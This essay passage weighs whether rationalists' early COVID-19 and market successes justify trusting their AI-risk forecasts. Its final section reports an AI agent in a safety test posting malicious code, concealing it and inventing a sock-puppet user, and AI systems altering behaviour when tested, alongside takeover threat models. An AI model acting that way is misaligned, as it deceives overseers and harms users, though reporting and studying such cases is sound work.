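He added in the comments that many epidemiologists and virologists had been right extremely early, though those in charge rarely were. He now preferred a single medical expert whose reasoning he could follow over a large organisation under political pressure. Yudkowsky did something similar on Japan, choosing well among experts who disagreed.

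Lewis was much less impressed by the amateurs' analysis than by their worrying. He complained of "obnoxious stupidity" in effective altruists' discussions of the pandemic. Some had worked out for themselves what any textbook would have told them, that dividing deaths by confirmed cases doesn't show how deadly a virus is, because some patients are still ill and many mild cases are never tested. He also thought that those who attacked the British government's early strategy were right only by chance, and that its scientific advisers had considered the same issues weeks earlier.

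His example of cloth masks has held up less well. He warned that they might do harm and cited a trial in which health workers who wore them did worse than a control group, though many in that group probably wore medical masks. One critic pointed out that the later consensus favoured medical masks and considered cloth ones better than nothing. Bouchard replied that a guess can turn out right without being well founded. Lewis is no longer sure that the pandemic supports his case for deferring to experts. He recalls serious mistakes by public health authorities, but also rationalists who devised routines for sterilising groceries and effective altruists who stuck copper tape around their buildings. He guesses that the amateurs corrected such mistakes sooner than most of public health did.

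In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and doctors, and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the pandemic (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts' median forecast for British deaths by the end of the year was 30,000, compared with 25,000 from the most numerate quarter of the public and 20,000 from the public as a whole. The official count was 75,346. The gap between the experts and the numerate laypeople was much wider for infections, which the experts put at 4 million and the numerate laypeople at 800,000. The best later estimate was 6.4 million.

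For each question, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, their ranges would have contained the true answer for about three questions out of four. The experts' ranges did so for an average of 1.8 questions, and the numerate laypeople's for 0.7. Being good with numbers therefore did not make up for not knowing the subject, at least for people who had not followed the epidemic closely. But Recchia and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to practised forecasters, and they note that a group on Metaculus appeared to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions.

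The nearest thing to a test of rationalists' foresight is the record of Metaculus, where they are well represented, and that record is mixed. One user informally compared its forecasts with those of experts and found the experts ahead at first, but Metaculus ahead after more results came in. In early May 2020, the median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths that year was 256,000 among the experts and 197,000 on Metaculus. The CDC eventually counted about 380,000.

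The experts' forecasts come from weekly surveys of infectious disease modellers that began on 18 February, reported in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022). In the first four surveys, the modellers' combined forecast for cases at the end of the week was on average about half the true number. But their 90% ranges were wide, and included the true number in all thirteen surveys.

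Individual rationalists' estimates of the death toll varied widely. In LessWrong's February *Open & Welcome Thread*, one commenter called 60 to 160 million deaths within about a year plausible. After more research, the same person put the chance of more than 50 million deaths at 10%, and then lowered it to 5%. Someone else expected fewer than a million. Countries recorded about 1.8 million deaths by the end of 2020, and the WHO estimates that the pandemic had caused roughly 15 million by the end of 2021.

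Falkovich wrote that the disease was 20 times as deadly as seasonal flu. If flu kills about one in a thousand of those it infects, that implies a death rate of 2%. The later estimates that Recchia and colleagues used were about 0.5% for the world and 1.2% for Britain, where the population is older. Some of his readers underestimated the danger instead. One, EGI, thought the reaction to the virus was probably much more dangerous than the virus itself.

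Skilled forecasters did badly too. On 20 February, a group of superforecasters, chosen by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later. There were more than that, and according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, the group had seen no reason to revise its forecast after two weeks. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander used this forecast to argue that the pandemic was very hard to predict. He thought people were wrong to treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, when even a modest chance of disaster justified easy precautions.

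### Did they act before governments?

The best version of the claim for rationalists is that they acted early. They didn't need a better forecast than Frieden's to buy beans, only the willingness to act on it before their friends did. Western governments also look worst on how early they acted. On 9 March Donald Trump was still comparing 22 American deaths from the virus with tens of thousands from flu. American officials at first advised the public against wearing masks, and one defender of the rationalists remembers urging his parents to wear them at the airport because rationalists recommended it. An emergency department worker in Australia found that LessWrong was regularly two or three days ahead of the hospital's policies, and that Alexander recommended masks on his blog a week before the local health authority did.

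Governments had reasons to delay that private citizens lacked. Officials may have played down masks to save them for hospitals. They also had to consider the risk of a false alarm. A commenter in the *Open & Welcome Thread* noted that SARS, MERS, Ebola and several kinds of flu had all frightened people without becoming global catastrophes. Another recalled that in 1976 the United States began mass vaccination against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and public health agencies lost credibility. A household that stocks up too soon can eat the food, and having less to lose partly explains why some people acted before the government.

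Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, later credited rationalist writers, and *Seeing the Smoke* in particular, with convincing him that Britain had to change course. Critics answer that this proves the writers were influential, not that they were insightful. One compared it to Kim Kardashian persuading Trump to free a prisoner, which showed that she could reach the president but not that she is an outstanding thinker on criminal justice.

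Bouchard also doubts the timing. Britain asked people to avoid unnecessary contact only on 16 March and announced a lockdown on the 23rd, after more than 200 scientists had publicly demanded tougher measures. Cummings may have needed those weeks to win over his colleagues, so the delay doesn't refute his account, but it makes the essay's effect on policy hard to judge. His testimony is good evidence, though, that even with access to the government's scientists, he had not yet found the danger obvious at the end of February.

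Those scientists may have understood more than the policy suggested. One of Lewis's critics, summarising the findings of Britain's public inquiry, wrote that ministers asked their advisers only to assess options the politicians had already chosen, and that ministers did not seriously consider a lockdown until very late. If so, Lewis could be right that the advisers were ahead of the amateurs, even if the amateurs were also right that the government was making a mistake.

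The rationalists compare less well with East Asian governments. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and banned mask exports on 24 January, two days before Barnett's post. One defender who rejects Bouchard's conclusion about the West concedes that Taiwanese officials, and perhaps ordinary Taiwanese people, were faster and better informed than the rationalists. Dai thought that Asian governments had learned from SARS to react quickly, much as the United States had learned from 2008 how to rescue its financial markets.

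## Do these cases give reason to trust AI-risk forecasts made against the consensus?

Wei Dai wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had posted his put-option trade partly to build credibility. He regretted that nobody had done so on a larger scale, for example by taking out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times early in the outbreak. People might then take effective altruists more seriously the next time they had to raise the alarm about "something even bigger". Many readers of that forum see advanced AI as that bigger danger.

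Others cite the market's failure rather than their own success. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, January 2023) tried to infer from interest rates when investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. People who expect to be far richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest. The simplest version of the theory is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they may die), *σ* is how much they want to even out their spending over time, and *g* is economic growth. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the American 30-year rate was 1.6%. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away,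 or investors were wrong and betting against them could earn a trillion dollars.

The three economists leaned towards trusting the market. Some of their readers disagreed, citing COVID-19. One argued that investors had been slow to react to a pandemic, even though a pandemic is a much more familiar idea than AI that turns against people. Others replied that the delay had lasted only days, and that anyone who bought shares on 20 February 2020 was about 20% ahead three years later.

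A better reason to doubt that interest rates reveal much about AI, and one that doesn't depend on the pandemic, is that a correct bet may pay off too late to be useful. Dai's options paid off within weeks, while money was still useful. According to a reply on the same forum, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a bet on the early arrival of transformative AI ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or too rich to need it. Chow and colleagues had suggested that investors could profit sooner, when others changed their minds, and mentioned that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had bet against 30-year government bonds. But few people will bet much on others changing their minds in time. As with the Bank of Japan, this removes a reason to defer to the consensus without showing that the contrarians are right.

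The journalist Dylan Matthews relies much less on analogy. His evidence is the community's record on AI itself, which is the right evidence for judging its AI forecasts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls being taken aback by how much people talked about AI at an effective altruism conference in 2015, and criticising them for it in Vox. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI back then "much, much more". He mentions COVID-19 once, as an example of how unprepared businesses are for sudden change, and doesn't mention Bitcoin or Japan.

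He calls his new trust a blunt heuristic and still doubts the wilder economic forecasts. Even so, his memory is probably selective. Of the people he met in 2015, he names Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded a well-known safety research group. He says he doesn't remember everyone. He also has some stake in the answer, because he works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

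### How much does one success prove?

Suppose people with insight win a certain kind of bold bet half the time, and people without it win one time in eight. If someone names a single bet in advance, a win is four times as likely if they have insight as if they don't. Winning would therefore raise a reader's estimate that the person has insight from, say, 10% to about 31%.

Suppose there were ten such bets and the public hears only about the best one. With insight, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Without insight, it is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The ratio falls from 4:1 to about 1.4:1, and the reader's 10% estimate rises only to 13%. With a hundred bets, at least one win is almost certain either way, so a success is almost no evidence of insight.

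This calculation assumes that the ten bets are independent, that the odds are the same for each, and that either all ten bettors have insight or none do. Trades on the virus were not independent, because they were all bets on the same event. The traders would mostly have won or lost together, which leaves less room for one lucky winner among many losers. A win at longer odds is also stronger evidence of insight. If people without insight won only one time in 100, a win by the best of ten bets would still favour insight by about 10 to 1. Bitcoin's early buyers might claim odds like that, though nobody knows how many other long shots people like them were considering.

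A complete list of dated predictions would help far more than another success story, because it would include the failures. With the original odds, one win in ten predictions would be evidence of about 38 to 1 against insight. Three wins would be nearly neutral, and five would favour insight by about 62 to 1. Someone who hears only about the best bet can't tell these records apart. The list would need to give a probability and a deadline for each prediction, and what experts or markets thought at the time.

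Dai's imagined advertisement would have met part of this need, because the public would have seen the warning before knowing the outcome. The list should also include less flattering forecasts. One reader of *AGI and the EMH* recalled taking part in a rationalist prediction tournament in mid-January 2020 in which only one participant thought COVID-19 was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

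### What the usual list leaves out

The best-known collection of misses is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Garfinkel was responding to Yudkowsky's view that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Two of Garfinkel's six examples are clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

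A third example is still partly unresolved. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who have some deep insights and, with little computing power, build an AI that rewrites itself and soon takes over the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and the past fifteen years have supported his view on that. Yudkowsky maintains that he came out of the debate better than Hanson did. His idea that AI would speed up its own development has held up better than his idea that a few programmers could build such an AI with little computing power. The leading companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

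Garfinkel's other examples are judgements about arguments. He thinks that Yudkowsky put the risk of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s on reasoning that had large gaps, that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice, and that he has never publicly reckoned with his mixed record. Readers who find Yudkowsky's arguments sound will not count the first two as misses.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, but critics still objected. One replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that cautious people have clean records mainly because they claim little. On this view, people should use Yudkowsky's record to decide which ideas deserve attention, without adopting his probabilities, and effective altruists' large shift towards his views counts strongly in his favour.

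Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually original but insisted that the probabilities matter. Another participant pointed out that preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in one out of two if the chance is 50%. Someone deciding which danger to work on therefore needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is, not just that both dangers deserve attention.

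Garfinkel himself later admitted that he had not shown how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve overall, that he had used the examples that first came to mind, and that he might drop the one about the theorem. He still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he pointed out that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. The two clear failures are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, especially since the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his present one. But neither a list of misses nor a list of hits shows how often a forecaster is right.

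The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case in *Epistemics* (2023), though without discussing Bitcoin or COVID-19. He criticises Hanson's view that some UFO sightings may well involve real craft built by secret groups on Earth or elsewhere, as well as Yudkowsky's claims about Japan. Hanson is also one of the contrarians whom Scott Aaronson praised for being right about the pandemic, so anyone who trusts him because of his successes has to decide how much weight to give his view on UFOs. Thorstad wants extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, and he ends by asking whether effective altruists have it for their claims about human extinction and explosive growth. That demand is reasonable, but two weak arguments on other subjects can't show that the arguments about AI fail to meet it.

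The omitted case that lost the most money is Sam Bankman-Fried's. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was getting rich to give the money away, and became one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. Prominent effective altruists worked with and vouched for him. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud.

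Professional investors also trusted Bankman-Fried, valuing FTX at $32 billion, so the community did no better or worse than the consensus. Yet many of its members knew him personally, and cryptocurrency was supposed to be a subject they understood better than others did. Judging a man's honesty is a different skill from forecasting technology, but so is trading options, and anyone who leaves out FTX for that reason should also leave out Dai's trade.

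### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself avoid this problem, and some have now been scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, including four on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of those four, and experts 24.6%. Three concerned language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

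Both groups thought progress this fast was unlikely, but on each of the four questions the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the questions as independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they probably provide closer to one question's worth of evidence. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The comparison supports people who expected rapid progress in AI, but it doesn't test rationalists as such.

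A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, comes closer. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people, mostly the site's own readers, to forecast AI progress that year. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so they resemble the community in question. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared their median forecasts with the results.

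| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
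| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a good record, and the forecasters' errors on capabilities and revenue were mostly underestimates. Some of the test scores were easier to predict than they seem, because about two thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The forecasters did worse at predicting society's response, and expected public concern to grow much more than it did.

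Matthews praises the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came 3rd and 14th in the survey, but a reader who knows only about them will overrate the 419 other participants. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three staff members of the group, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, in 10th, 16th and 41st place, though it includes only people who agreed to publish their names. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The survey had no comparison group of people who thought AI would make little progress, so it can't show how far this community was ahead of anyone else.

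Opinion has since moved in the community's direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel that rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means "technology of the decade" and 8 means "technology of the century". In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Many still expect slower progress than the community does. The median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work around 2050, assuming it does so this century. But they may be underestimating AI again. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

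The rationalist community has earned some trust on the speed of AI progress. Its members took the possibility of rapid progress seriously long before most institutions did, and their recent forecasts have been fairly accurate.

### Forecasts of AI takeover

Someone can be right about the pace of AI progress and still be wrong in predicting a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, AI systems would also have to pursue aims that people didn't intend, people would have to fail to notice or correct this in time, and the systems would have to win the resulting struggle.

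The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the danger to humanity. This evidence is weak, because only a few of the questions concerned AI and most participants were fairly skilled, which makes differences harder to detect. Still, a profit on Bitcoin can hardly show whose estimate of the risk to trust if accuracy within the same tournament doesn't.

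Time will not settle the matter quickly either. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and even the American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

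Suppose a listener gives Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% an even chance of being right. If the year passes without a takeover, the listener's confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If a takeover happens, nobody will be checking the forecasts.

Parts of the argument can be checked sooner. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example Christiano gave from a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When people got in its way, it hid what it had done and invented a second user to vouch for the code. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Such cases bear out the prediction that capable systems would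 sometimes deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but they don't show how likely it is that such a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

The warning no longer comes only from outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the same event that for most of his career he had assumed machines smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks such machines are closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to control them. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's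 chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

These opinions are not all independent. Christiano has debated Yudkowsky for years, and some people who took AI risk seriously early, such as Olah, later founded or joined the companies whose employees signed. Hinton's change of mind is stronger evidence, because he came to the worry late and against his earlier hopes. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were more hopeful than the lecturers in Toronto, with 57.5% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That is compatible with a serious risk of disaster but not with near-certain doom.

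A newcomer therefore doesn't need the Bitcoin or put-option stories to take the danger seriously, since people who build these systems now describe it themselves. But Yudkowsky's near-certainty that everyone will die remains a contrarian view even among people who fear AI, and the employees' statement gives no probability.
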